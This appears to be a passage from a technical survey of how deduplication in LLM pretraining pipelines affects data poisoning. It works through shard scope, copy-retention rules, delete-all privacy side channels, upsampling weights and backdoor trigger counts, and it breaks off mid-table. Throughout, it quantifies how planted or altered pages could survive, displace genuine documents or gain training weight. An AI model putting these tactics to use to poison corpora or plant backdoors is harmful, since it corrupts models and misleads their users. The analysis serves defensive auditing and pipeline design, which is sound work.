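Searching each shard separately means that copies in different shards never meet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, object that the number of surviving copies then depends on how many shards the builder happened to use and which documents landed together. The team, from Tencent, works this out for software that deletes every copy that has a match in its own shard. If an attacker's C copies land at random in N shards,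 a given copy is alone in its shard only if the other C − 1 copies all land elsewhere. The chance of this is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1), so the expected number of survivors, g, is

g = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

This number rises at first and then falls. With 57 shards, 50 copies leave about 21 and 250 copies leave about three.

Wang and colleagues liked the shape of this curve, because it spares text with few copies and nearly eliminates text with many. When they inspected samples, the most repeated pieces were mainly menus, notices and advertisements, while pieces with only a few copies were more often quotations or ordinary paragraphs. So they kept the curve and dropped the shards:

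1. Split every document at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the ends of sentences. Join any piece shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows it.
2. Replace numbers, such as dates and prices, with a placeholder, except in code. Then hash each piece and count its copies across the whole corpus.
3. Calculate how many copies of each piece to keep. The formula is 1 + (g − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up, where L is the length of the piece in characters. Pieces of 512 characters or more keep one copy, as do pieces for which g is below 1. N is now just a setting, which they put at 33.3.
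4. Keep that many copies, in order of document ID, and mark the rest. Delete marked text only where it forms an unbroken run of at least 100 characters.

The table applies the three rules to a 900-character payload, made of sentences about 100 characters long, planted on otherwise different pages. The shard columns assume these pages are spread randomly across 57 shards.

| Copies planted | Left if copies with a match in their shard all go | Left if each shard keeps one | Left under the rule by Wang and colleagues |
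|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 50 | 21 | 33 | 10 |
| 250 | 3 | 56 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 57 | 1 |

The rule also works on short comments. A 220-byte comment of four sentences would become four pieces, and the software would match each one anywhere in the corpus. If the attacker posted the comment 1,000 times, the rule would leave one copy, whereas the *Olmo 3* minimum would leave all 1,000. The rule would keep the most copies, 12, if the attacker posted about 33.

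The software still needs exact matches, apart from numbers, so it would not delete a comment with one word changed in every sentence or a trigger phrase inside an otherwise original sentence. It would also keep a repeated sentence of fewer than 100 characters that always stands between unrepeated ones, because it never deletes runs that short.

Wang and colleagues tested how the method affects model quality, without planting any poison. They trained models on versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. Their method scored 52.90 after MinHash, compared with 52.79 for a sharded suffix array, 52.14 for keeping exactly one copy of each piece, and 51.51 for MinHash alone. The lead over the suffix array could be noise, but the gap between their rule and keeping one copy is more convincing and gives builders a reason to leave some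 repetition in the corpus. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, also found a modest benefit from removing repeated passages. Adding this step to exact hashing and MinHash raised their average score from 48.20 to 49.15.

Counting repeated passages may help an auditor more than deleting them. Even after MinHash deduplication, lines that occurred more than once made up about 46% of the text that Wang and colleagues analysed. A list of the most repeated passages and the sites they came from would reveal a copied comment campaign that no document-level report would show.

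### Matching by meaning

An attacker who rewrites every sentence leaves nothing for hashes or suffix arrays to find. Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

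The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are largely unrelated.

Later pipelines tend to follow SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video. The pipeline computed an embedding for each clip, sorted the embeddings into 10,000 clusters, and compared pairs only within each cluster. It kept the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates, which removed about 30% of the training data. For a billion items in clusters of equal size, comparing only within clusters would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 10,000. However, two paraphrases in different clusters are never compared, just like copies in different shards.

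Builders then have to choose a similarity threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a web corpus, gives 0.95 as a typical fixed value. In an invented example, a planted article and its paraphrase have a similarity of 0.92, while the manuals for two versions of the same program have a similarity of 0.96. A threshold of 0.95 keeps the paraphrase and discards one of the manuals. Lowering it to 0.90 catches the paraphrase but discards many more genuine documents with similar content.

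The *CuraWeb* builders ran into this problem with technical documents. They saved a substantial number of them by replacing the fixed cut-off with a weighted vote for pairs that scored between 0.90 and 1.00. Matching by meaning is still tempting because, after they had removed documents with matching word sequences, some clusters still held hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst case 99.96% of a cluster was redundant.

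Semantic deduplication should work best against whole poisoned articles that make the same claim in different words. If every paraphrase scored above the threshold, it could reduce the 600 rewordings in the earlier example to one. It should be much less effective against poisoned comments, because an embedding of a 500-word page about gardening mostly represents gardening, and a 38-word comment about cars will barely change it. The effect on documents full of random tokens is harder to predict. An embedding model might place them all close together because none of them means anything, and semantic deduplication would then collapse a group that MinHash misses. A builder could easily test this with the embedding model the pipeline already uses.

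The embeddings are useful even if the builder deletes nothing. The *Cosmos* builders used theirs to make a search engine for the whole training set and looked for problems with it. An auditor who has found one planted article could search a text corpus the same way for others that make the same claim.

Deletion can also help the attacker. An article claiming that one vaccine is safer than another and an article refuting it discuss the same products and studies, so many embedding models would place them very close together. If their similarity exceeds the threshold, the software treats the false article and its correction as duplicates, and the retention rule determines which one stays in the corpus.

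## Where duplicates are searched for and which copy is kept

Deduplication software can find copies only among the documents it compares. Few corpus builders compare every document with every other, so the number of planted documents that survive depends partly on where the software searches. When it finds a group of copies, a retention rule determines which one stays. If the copies differ slightly, the rule may keep an altered text and discard the genuine one.

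### One snapshot or all of them

The narrowest scope in common use is a single snapshot, which means deduplicating each snapshot separately and then combining the results. A page that stays online appears in many snapshots, so S copies of a text captured in S snapshots can remain in the combined corpus.

Searching for duplicates within each snapshot separately can leave many copies of a document. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus made from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 other sources. Its sample record is a blog post, and the software found 166 copies of it in 57 snapshots. A search within each snapshot would have left 57 copies, while the search across the whole corpus left one.

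The figures in *Olmo 3* show the same effect for an entire crawl. Removing exact copies only within each snapshot would have left about 29.4 billion documents, an average of 2.3 copies of each distinct text, instead of 12.8 billion.

Suppose an attacker's pages stay online for a year in which Common Crawl publishes 12 snapshots, and each snapshot has a one-half chance of including each page. The crawler then captures about 6,000 documents from 1,000 pages. The table shows how many of these documents remain if the text of each page never changes and no filter removes any. The row for shards assumes that the builder splits the corpus at random into 32 parts and searches each part separately.

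| Where the software searches | Same text on all 1,000 pages | Different text on each page |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Each snapshot separately | 12 | 6,000 |
| Each of 32 random shards separately | 32 | about 5,500 |
| Whole corpus | 1 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, the 1,000 texts are completely different, so no word-matching method can link them. The scope of the search still changes the result sixfold, because the crawler captures each page about six times and a wide search removes the repeat captures.

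The builders of FineWeb, the English corpus that preceded FineWeb2, searched for duplicates within one web-crawl snapshot at a time. Small test models trained on the result scored higher than models trained on text deduplicated across all snapshots. Wang and colleagues also got better scores from a rule that left some repetition than from one that kept a single copy. These results are a reason to search within single snapshots, but doing so gives extra weight to any page that stays online long enough to appear in several of them, including a planted one.

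RedPajama-V2's builders searched its 84 snapshots for duplicates one at a time, starting with the newest and working backwards, and removed from each any text already found in a newer one. For identical copies, this leaves as many documents as a search of the whole corpus would, and the newest copy always survives. When another snapshot comes out, a builder must either repeat the search starting from that snapshot or check its pages against the existing corpus, in which case the older copies stay.

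*TxT360* and FineWeb2 searched all their snapshots together. The *TxT360* builders wanted other teams to be able to easily adjust how much weight each kind of text receives. FineWeb2 searched each language separately and recorded how many documents each cluster had contained, so that its builders could later experiment with giving repeated text more weight. In their tests, deduplication generally improved the models, though the gain varied greatly between languages.

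### Copies in different sources

A corpus usually has sources other than the general crawl, so searching every crawl snapshot may still miss copies in the other sources. The *TxT360* builders compared web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia, court opinions and other collections, but left code out of the corpus because they expected it to overlap little with the rest. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a single process that removes duplicates within each source and across the mixture.

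*Olmo 3* describes separate deduplication for web pages and for scientific PDFs. It also includes FineMath, whose mathematical pages come from Common Crawl, as the general web pages do, so the same page could be in both pools. If no step compared the two pools, a page in both would have been used about five times in total, based on each pool's average rate of use.

Splitting by language has a smaller effect. Identical texts always get the same language label, so they end up in the same pool. A page that mixes two languages might get a different label after someone changes a paragraph, so its two versions would never be compared.

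### Copies in different shards

If deduplication runs separately on each shard of a corpus, it leaves one copy of a repeated document in every shard that contained it.

With N shards and random assignment, a given copy misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/N. All C copies miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^C. The expected number of shards that contain a copy is therefore

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^C)

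With 100 copies and 32 shards, about 31 copies survive, from 32 × (1 − 0.042). With ten copies, about nine survive, so deduplicating within each shard barely reduces small groups. With a thousand, 32 survive, which is the most that can.

*Olmo 3* used 32 shards, but the figure of 31 does not apply to identical copies, because the builders had already removed those by searching the whole corpus. It could apply to near-duplicates, such as 100 copies of an article that each print a different date. How many near-duplicates remain depends on how documents were assigned to shards. *Olmo 3* gives no rule for this, though it states that the shards were approximately equal in size.

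The table gives the approximate number of copies left from two groups of near-duplicates, with 104 snapshots and 32 shards, assuming that the software matches all near-duplicates within a shard. One group is a page that the crawler captured in 40 consecutive snapshots, and the other is an article that appears on 100 different sites in one snapshot. The copies in each group differ slightly from one another.

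| How the builder assigns documents to shards | One page, 40 snapshots | 100 sites, one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23 | 31 |
| By web address | 1 | 31 |
| By snapshot, three or four to a shard | 13 | 1 |

Assigning documents to shards by web address removes almost all repeat captures of a page, but gives no extra help in removing an article that appears on many sites. Assigning them by snapshot does the reverse. An auditor who knows only the number of shards cannot tell which method was used.

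Sharding also changes how the software treats large groups. *Olmo 3* used stricter matching for clusters with 500 or more members in a single shard. A family of near-duplicates scattered at random across the shards would need about 16,000 members to average 500 per shard. Within each shard, the software would usually compare every pair from a smaller family exactly.

A builder can also divide the work by MinHash bucket value instead of by document. MinHash gives each document one bucket value per band, so each machine can take a range of values and list the documents from the whole corpus that share one. This can find near-duplicates wherever they came from. With 26 bands, the 12.7 billion documents in the *Olmo 3* pool would produce about 330 billion bucket values, and the software would have to combine all the resulting links between documents at the end. This takes more sorting and coordination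 than 32 independent jobs, but it removes the effect of shard assignment.

### Keeping the newest copy

*Olmo 3* used a different rule at each stage, keeping an arbitrary copy from each set of identical documents and the most recently crawled copy from each set of near-duplicates. Keeping the newest version makes sense for ordinary pages, because publishers correct mistakes and update facts.

The same preference could let a later altered copy replace the original. Someone could republish a 1,000-word article with one 50-word passage rewritten to contain a false claim. The two versions would share 942 of 1,050 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.90, and the *Olmo 3* settings would almost certainly match them if they were in the same shard. If the crawler fetched the altered version last, the software would keep it and delete the original, even if the corpus had contained 40 captures of the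 original and only one of the altered version.

If near-duplicate removal keeps the newest version, an arbitrary choice among exact copies makes it easier for an altered article to replace the original. An unchanged article may have been online from 2016 to 2024, but the kept copy carries only its own crawl date, which could be 2017. An altered version from 2020 would then count as newer, even though the crawler found the original again in 2024. If the software chose at random and half the captures of the original came before the altered version, it would discard the original half the time. A builder could prevent this by giving the kept copy the latest crawl date in its group of identical copies.

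When a planted comment appears under someone else's article, the newest copy of the page is clean only if a moderator deleted the comment before the crawler's last visit. A rule that keeps the earliest copy might preserve the comment even after a moderator deletes it.

### Other retention rules

The software for Reflection's Beam model keeps whichever matching document ranks higher by source and quality, with fixed rules for breaking ties. It would therefore keep the original in a trusted collection over a false version on an obscure website.

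The ranking gives less protection when both versions are ordinary web pages. A quality score usually reflects how a page is written, and a false article can be well written. Trusted sources can also be poisoned. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles, deduplication could keep the edited version and discard correct older copies from other websites, because Wikipedia would probably rank above them.

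For identical code files, *Beam Model Technical Report* describes keeping the copy from the repository with more stars and forks. These are rough measures of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and someone with many accounts can raise both. The choice of copy determines which repository's record stays attached to the file, but does not change the file's text.

The table compares these rules with others a builder might use, for the case where a genuine page and an altered version of it are in the same cluster.

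| Copy that the software keeps | When the altered version stays | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | The crawler fetched it last | A site that republishes an article can replace the original publisher |
| Earliest | The crawler reached it before the original | Corrections and updates disappear |
| Random | More often when there are more altered versions | Results change between runs unless the builder fixes the random seed |
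| Longest | It adds text to the original | Pages with more comments and menus win |
| Highest-ranked | It is in a preferred source or has a better quality score | The original loses if its source has a low rank |
| Version with the most identical copies | The attacker posts more copies than the original has | An outdated version with many captures beats a correction |

Choosing at random which copy to keep is less safe when the software removes exact copies first. Suppose 200 news sites carry an identical story and one other site carries an altered version. A random choice among all 201 pages would keep the altered version about 0.5% of the time. But if exact deduplication first reduces the 200 identical pages to one, a random choice between the two remaining documents would keep the altered version half the time. With nine different altered versions, it would keep one of them 90% of the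 time.

Keeping the longest copy is the easiest rule to exploit, since a payload added to a genuine page always makes it longer. If the similarity threshold is 0.8, a 500-word page can gain up to 124 words and still match the original. The rule exists because the longest version is often the one that text extraction handled best.

If the rule is to keep the earliest or newest copy, an attacker can't easily forge the date when it comes from the crawler, but can write any publication date on their own page. Even with crawl dates, keeping the earliest copy fails when the crawler reaches the attacker's copy of a new or little-known page before the original.

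The order of deduplication and quality filtering also affects which documents remain. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated first so that they could see directly how each filtering experiment changed the final dataset. With this order, if the kept copy is an altered one full of symbols or repeated words, the filters may remove it after the other versions have already been discarded, leaving no version in the corpus. Filtering first avoids this loss, but the filters then have to process all the duplicates.

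Whatever rule decides which copy is kept, a builder can record what it deleted. For each cluster, the record could include the address, date and hash of every copy, so that an auditor could look for cases where one late page replaced many older ones from established sites. Such records are hard to reconstruct later. At first, the *TxT360* builders stored only the number of copies of each document, not the snapshots they came from. Running deduplication again would have cost too much, so they labelled those snapshots "unknown".

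### Deleting every copy

Some deduplication software deletes every copy in a group instead of keeping one. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues call this delete-all in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They note that it is simpler to implement than keeping one copy, and that builders have used both methods.

Under delete-all, anyone could remove a page from the corpus by publishing a copy of it. The rule is hardly practical for whole documents when a builder searches a hundred snapshots, because it would also remove every page the crawler had captured twice. Delete-all is more plausible for repeated passages.

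The main text of *Olmo 3* describes keeping one occurrence of repeated text, but its appendix describes removing every occurrence of repeated 500-byte sequences, except where other rules remove a longer span. If the appendix is right, someone could erase a passage from a genuine page by repeating it on other pages, provided at least one of them was in the same shard as the genuine page. With 57 shards and random assignment, 100 pages would give an 83% chance of that.

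### What the privacy experiments found

Debenedetti and colleagues tested how well planted duplicates reveal what is in a training set. Their attack is a form of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular item was in the training data. They chose 250 target images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and trained each model on a random half of the collection plus the planted images.

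The simplest version works as follows:

1. The attacker plants a copy of the target image with a wrong label, for example a picture of a cat labelled as a ship.
2. If the target is in the training set, delete-all removes both the target and the planted copy. If it is not, the planted copy has no match and stays.
3. The attacker asks the trained model about the image. A model that is confident in the wrong label has learned from the planted copy, so the target was absent. A model that isn't has probably never seen the planted copy, so the target was present.

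The table gives the share of targets in the training set that the attacker correctly identified. The researchers set the test so that the attacker wrongly identified only 0.01% of absent images as present.

| Deduplication | Planted images per target | Targets correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| None (best earlier attack) | 8 | 6.3% |
| Every copy deleted | 1 | 98.0% |
| Exact copies, one kept | 1 | 40.9% |
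| Near-duplicates, one kept | 8 | 90.4% |

The third row is lower because, when the target is present, the software keeps either the target or the planted copy at random. Half the time the planted copy stays, just as it would if the target were absent.

To get around this, the researchers planted eight images, each with an embedding similarity of about 0.9 to the target but only about 0.81 to the other planted images. The software treated two images as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9, so it kept all eight when the target was absent. When the target was present, it linked the planted images into one group of duplicates, and the software kept only one of the nine images.

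The attack worked because of this difference between eight survivors and one. An earlier method planted several identical copies, which deduplication reduced to one whether or not the target was there, and its success rate fell to about 1% or less. When the researchers' guess of the threshold was off by up to 2%, an average of six planted images remained without the target and one with it, so small random changes to the threshold would not prevent the attack.

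They also describe a version for text, aimed at software that cuts repeated passages. Suppose the attacker knows everything in a medical form except the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants overlapping pieces of the completed form, each between two unusual markers. The software cuts the pieces that match the real form, which joins the markers on either side. A model trained on the result should assign the joined markers a higher probability for the correct diagnosis than for the others. The text left after deduplication can therefore reveal information about what was removed.

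### Displacing genuine documents

Debenedetti and colleagues measured privacy leakage. The idea that the same mechanism could be used to remove true documents, and so make a false claim more prominent, is an inference from their results.

If an attacker planted eight near-duplicates of a genuine document and deduplication kept one of the nine at random, the genuine document would survive only one time in nine. At most one planted document would remain, so planting pages that resemble a true article is a poor way to get many poisoned documents into a corpus. It might work for someone who mainly wants the true article removed.

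There is some evidence that planted data can suppress genuine data through a similar defence. Debenedetti and colleagues studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes to the model. A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose changes look too similar, since they may be working together to poison the model. The researchers added a malicious participant with other photographs of the person who appeared most often in an honest participant's data. FoolsGold reduced the weight of both participants, and neither contributed much to the model after that.

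The researchers again used this to detect whether the honest participant was present. They guessed correctly 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a method that didn't exploit the defence. The experiment had only five honest participants, with 90 images each, so it is weak evidence about a web corpus. But it shows that a rule meant to remove coordinated poison can also suppress honest data that resembles it, and a text filter that deletes suspicious clusters could have the same weakness.

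In a web corpus, a planted near-duplicate could displace a genuine document only if the two were compared. When each shard is deduplicated separately, they must be in the same shard. With 32 random shards, a single planted page has about a 3% chance of being in the genuine page's shard. With ten planted pages, the chance that at least one is in that shard is 27%, and with 100 it is 96%. Sharding therefore gives genuine documents some protection from displacement, although it also lets more near-duplicates survive. If slightly different versions of the genuine page are in different shards, the attacker would have to displace all of them.

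The retention rule would also have to keep the planted page instead of the genuine one, and losing the genuine page would have to matter. Most well-known facts appear in many independently written documents, so deleting one would change little. The risk is greater for information with only one source, such as a small company's statement about a product fault or a correction that only one newspaper published. Even if 200 sites republish that correction word for word, deduplication may leave only one copy in the corpus, and if the planted page replaces that copy, the correction is lost completely.

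Displacement can also happen without an attacker. Some websites republish other people's articles with small changes, and if the crawler visits such a site after the original, the newest-copy rule keeps the republished version. An auditor therefore needs more evidence than a missing original to conclude that someone removed it on purpose.

### Whether to deduplicate anyway

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that their results were not a reason to stop deduplicating. Models are much more likely to memorize text that occurs many times, so the researchers judged the privacy risk of leaving duplicates in the data to be far greater than the risk from their attacks. They hope for new methods that remove duplicates without creating this kind of leak.

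They found that deduplication conflicts with differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the model. The method works well only on deduplicated data, because privacy loss grows exponentially with the number of copies of a record. But deduplicating before training invalidates the guarantee, because adding one record can cause the software to remove several others, so the change to the training data is no longer limited to that record.

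## When deduplication raises the weight of a poisoned document

Deduplication shrinks the corpus, so any document that had no copies, including a poisoned one, makes up a larger share of what remains. Some builders then repeat the documents that used to have copies. Others repeat documents with high quality scores or have a language model rewrite them. Each of these steps can multiply a poisoned document that survived deduplication.

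### A larger share of a smaller corpus

Deduplication cut the *Olmo 3* web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so a page with no copies made up about four times as large a share of the documents afterward. If an attacker posts 600 rewordings of a poisoned page and deduplication matches none of them, all 600 get this increase.

Whether the model also sees the poisoned documents more often depends on how the builder sets the length of training. A builder who trains once on the whole corpus shows each page to the model once, with or without deduplication. A builder who trains on a fixed number of tokens draws only part of the corpus, so each page is more likely to be drawn if the pool is smaller. *Olmo 3* used each page in its web pool 0.55 times on average. If the pool had kept all its copies, and they were of average length, it would have been about four times as large and the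 average would have been 0.14. The model would then have seen the 600 rewordings about 83 times in total, compared with about 330 after deduplication.

Deduplication can change the balance between two opposing claims much more. Suppose a health agency warns that a medicine is unsafe for children, and 3,000 websites repost the notice word for word. Someone else posts 50 differently worded pages claiming that it is safe. Before deduplication, the warning accounts for 98% of these pages. Afterwards, one copy of the warning remains beside the 50 false pages, so it accounts for 2%.

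This example assumes that nobody wrote about the medicine in their own words. As with displaced pages, the risk is greater for subjects that websites mostly cover by republishing one text, such as product recalls and local news.

Corpus builders have noticed this change in share in work that wasn't about poisoning. Penedo and colleagues cite an argument, made for the earlier FineWeb corpus, that removing smaller groups of copies as well as the largest gives extra weight to unique but disordered, low-quality pages. Poisoned documents full of random tokens would be an extreme case of such pages.

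A few planted pages have the largest effect in small corpora. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 474 of them have more than 1,000 documents. Ten planted pages would make up about 1% of a corpus of 1,000 documents. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web text of low-resource languages.

### Attacks that depend on share and attacks that depend on number

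If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, the model learns how to respond to it only from those documents, and unrelated text adds no conflicting examples. Whether a backdoor works should therefore depend mostly on the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed was nearly constant across models and datasets of different sizes.

The effect of a false claim about a well-known subject should depend on the claim's share of the documents on that subject, because the model also trains on the others. A false claim about an obscure subject is closer to a backdoor, because there are few other documents for it to outweigh.

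The training experiments by Graf and colleagues allow a rough check. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did this 52% to 55% of the time. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given poison rate, larger models were trained on more poison. The table shows some of their results, with poison token counts calculated from the rates.

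| Model parameters | Poison's share of tokens | Poison tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The effect follows the number of poison tokens much more closely than their share. In the second and third rows, the share differs tenfold, but the number of poison tokens and the effect are almost the same. The last two rows show the same pattern.

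Model size changes along with the amount of text, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Direct comparisons of the companies may also be rare in ordinary web text, so the poison probably had little to compete with. The effect largely disappeared after instruction tuning, the later training on example conversations, falling from 17.6 points to 2.7 in the 709-million-parameter model. Still, these results suggest that a fourfold increase in the poison's share matters less on its own than anything that increases how often the model trains on the poison.

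### Repeating documents that used to have copies

Some builders keep one document from each cluster of duplicates, record how many copies it had, and repeat it in training according to that number. This is called duplication-aware upsampling, or rehydration. They reason that people tend to copy and preserve good pages, so a page with several copies is more likely to be worth repeating.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters that uses the weights introduced with *TxT360*:

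| Copies found | Times the kept document appears in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

The published brackets overlap at five copies. The builders chose these values by judgement, with some help from small experiments. Documents from outside Common Crawl get a weight of 2 if they appeared more than once.

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies, so posting the same text many times adds very little exposure. An attacker who posts one text 1,200 times gets 10 exposures. But two postings give 3 exposures, one more than the number of copies posted. The table shows what 168 postings would produce if the crawler captured each one once, every page passed the filters, and the software matched all the copies.

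| How the attacker uses 168 postings | Surviving count | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|
| One text, 168 times | 1 | 8 |
| 28 texts, 6 times each | 28 | 140 |
| 168 texts, once each | 168 | 168 |
| 84 texts, twice each | 84 | 252 |

In the last row, plain deduplication would leave the attacker with 84 exposures. These weights triple that, exceeding the 168 the attacker would have had without deduplication.

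An attacker may not need the second posting, because a page that stays online can appear in several snapshots. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages that stayed online for a year, each with a different text, deduplicating the whole corpus left 1,000 documents. Most of them had between two and ten captures, so their average weight would be about 4.2. The model would train on them about 4,200 times in total, which is 70% of the number without deduplication.

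How much extra weight a poisoned page gains depends on which copies the software counts. *K2-V2* describes removing about 17% of documents as exact duplicates before the near-duplicate step, but doesn't specify whether those copies count towards the weights. If they don't, a page that never changed might gain little extra weight, while a page that printed a new date at every visit would gain the full amount, because its copies would not be exact duplicates.

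The highest weights apply to very little of the training data. Documents with more than 100 copies made up about 0.4% of the *K2-V2* mix, and those with more than 1,000 made up less than 0.01%. Documents with two to five copies made up about 25%. An auditor could reasonably inspect the few documents with the most copies, but a planted text posted twice would be in the same bracket as a quarter of the mix.

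### A planted copy can inherit the weight of the original

When a cluster contains a genuine page and an altered version of it, the kept document gets the weight of all the copies. *K2-V2* describes keeping documents from curated sources over Common Crawl pages, and newer documents over older ones, so an altered page that replaces an older original also gets the original's repetitions.

Under these rules, the blog post with 166 copies from *TxT360* would appear in training eight times. Suppose someone had posted a false comment under the post shortly before the last capture, and the software matched that version with the others and kept it. The comment would be in only one of the 166 original captures but in all eight repetitions in training.

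A builder could avoid this by using different members of the cluster instead of repeating one. For the two Salesforce models described in *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) kept several near-duplicates from each cluster so that upsampled documents would vary in wording. If a builder drew eight of the 166 copies at random, the altered one would have about a 5% chance of being among them.

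The same method helps less when the attacker wrote the whole cluster. The model then trains on several versions of the poison instead of one version repeated, and the variety may make the poison more effective.

### Whether the number of copies indicates quality

Upsampling by count is useful only if copied documents are better than others. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested this on DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus that still contained many duplicates because its builders had searched for them one shard at a time. They used different methods to select 138 billion of its 3.8 trillion tokens, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection, and averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks.

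| How they chose the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 |
| Sample at random without removing duplicates | 44.4 |
| Keep one copy of documents that had at least seven | 45.8 |
| Keep one copy of documents that rank high on both copies and a quality score | 46.1 |

The second and third rows suggest that copied documents were better on average. A random sample of such a large corpus contains few duplicates, but it is more likely to include a document that had many copies. The fourth row also suggests that copied documents were better, although that selection removed over 96% of the documents.

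Evidence on counts alone is less clear than the table suggests. In another test, Fang and colleagues ranked documents only by number of copies and kept the top-ranked ones, and the model scored 41.7. On both measures the paper reports, the scores are identical to those for removing duplicates and sampling at random, so one of the entries may be a mistake. The experiment also used text that had already passed strict filters, which would have removed much of the copied spam.

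Penedo and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at text before filtering. They used their filters to estimate the quality of each cluster size:

1. Record how many copies each kept document had.
2. Run the filters and calculate the percentage of all documents that they remove.
3. Calculate the same percentage separately for each cluster size.
4. Give a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, and a weight of 1 to every size with a removal rate above the overall one.
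5. Interpolate to set the weights between these points.

Suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents and 30% of those in clusters of the best size. With straight-line interpolation, a cluster size with a 40% removal rate would get a weight of 5.5.

In French, the filters removed an above-average share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. Most other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern, though the best cluster size varied with the size of the corpus. The team therefore criticised the *TxT360* weights, which repeat the most-copied documents the most and use fixed brackets that suit a small corpus badly because its clusters are smaller. The *K2-V2* builders also found that clusters of 1,000 or more documents in their own data usually contained standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, yet they still gave these clusters the highest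 weight.

Penedo and colleagues trained test models on 350 billion tokens and found that their weights generally improved the results, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. A poisoned text posted thousands of times would probably get a weight of 1. But a smaller cluster could get the maximum weight with far fewer copies than the *K2-V2* rule requires, which is more than 1,000. If clusters of five got the highest weight in some language, five postings would give ten exposures.

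The filters also select by cluster size, not by individual document, so a planted text that passes them gets the same weight as honest documents with the same number of copies.

### Repeating documents by quality score

*Olmo 3* repeats documents by quality score and ignores duplicate counts, so an attacker gains nothing from posting the same text twice. It divides the web pool into 24 topics and sorts the documents in each topic into 20 equal tiers by score. A curve for each topic sets how many times documents from each tier appear in training. In one example, the curve discards the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times.

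This rule can increase a planted document's exposures more than duplicate counts do. Under the *K2-V2* weights, 168 postings give at most 252 exposures if the crawler captures each posting once. In the *Olmo 3* example, 168 different texts would get at most 1,176 exposures, if all of them reached the top tier. At the average rate for general web pages, they would get about 92.

How close an attacker could get depends on the classifier. *Olmo 3* trained its classifier to separate ordinary web pages from four collections of chatbot conversations, instructions and simple explanations. A high score therefore means that a page resembles that material, not that it is accurate, so a clear, friendly explanation of something false could easily score well.

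A planted comment mostly takes the score of the page it appears on, so a comment under an excellent article would appear in training as often as the article. The page's influence on the score probably also explains a result from Graf and colleagues. They had a language model repeatedly revise planted comments, using feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but survival did not improve significantly.

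*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same kind of curve over 20 tiers, using a classifier trained on labels from a stronger language model. The model's builders wanted a classifier that ranks documents reliably over the whole range of scores, because the repeat rate depends on the tier. A simple filter either passes or rejects a planted page, but with a curve, a scoring error near the top can change how often the model sees the page several times over.

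Builders can also repeat a whole filtered corpus. Fang and colleagues got better models from ten passes over DCLM-baseline, which holds roughly the best-scoring tenth of a larger corpus, than from one pass over the larger corpus, though they had to adjust the training settings. A poisoned document that passed the stricter filter would appear in training ten times instead of once.

Nijkamp and colleagues record the duplicate count as one of several quality signals and let the builder choose the weight when sampling the data. They object to leaving some duplicates in place, because the remaining copies silently change the training mix. Their pipeline upsamples documents separately for each signal and then merges the results, so that no single signal dominates.

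Fang and colleagues instead ranked each document by the worse of its copy count and its quality score. Upsampling on each signal separately could still repeat a badly written page because it had 500 copies, but the worse-of-two rule would rank it low. An attacker's document would have to do well on both measures to rank high. Nobody seems to have compared the two rules on poisoned data.

### Rewriting stages

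Some corpus builders have a language model turn web pages into questions and answers as well as paraphrase them. If they keep the original and add the new versions, one document that survived deduplication becomes several. Builders usually add these versions after deduplication, and word matching would miss most of them even if they came earlier, because their wording differs.

Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing on four kinds of planted text, which they inserted into pages that had passed all the filters. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every page once, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

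| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
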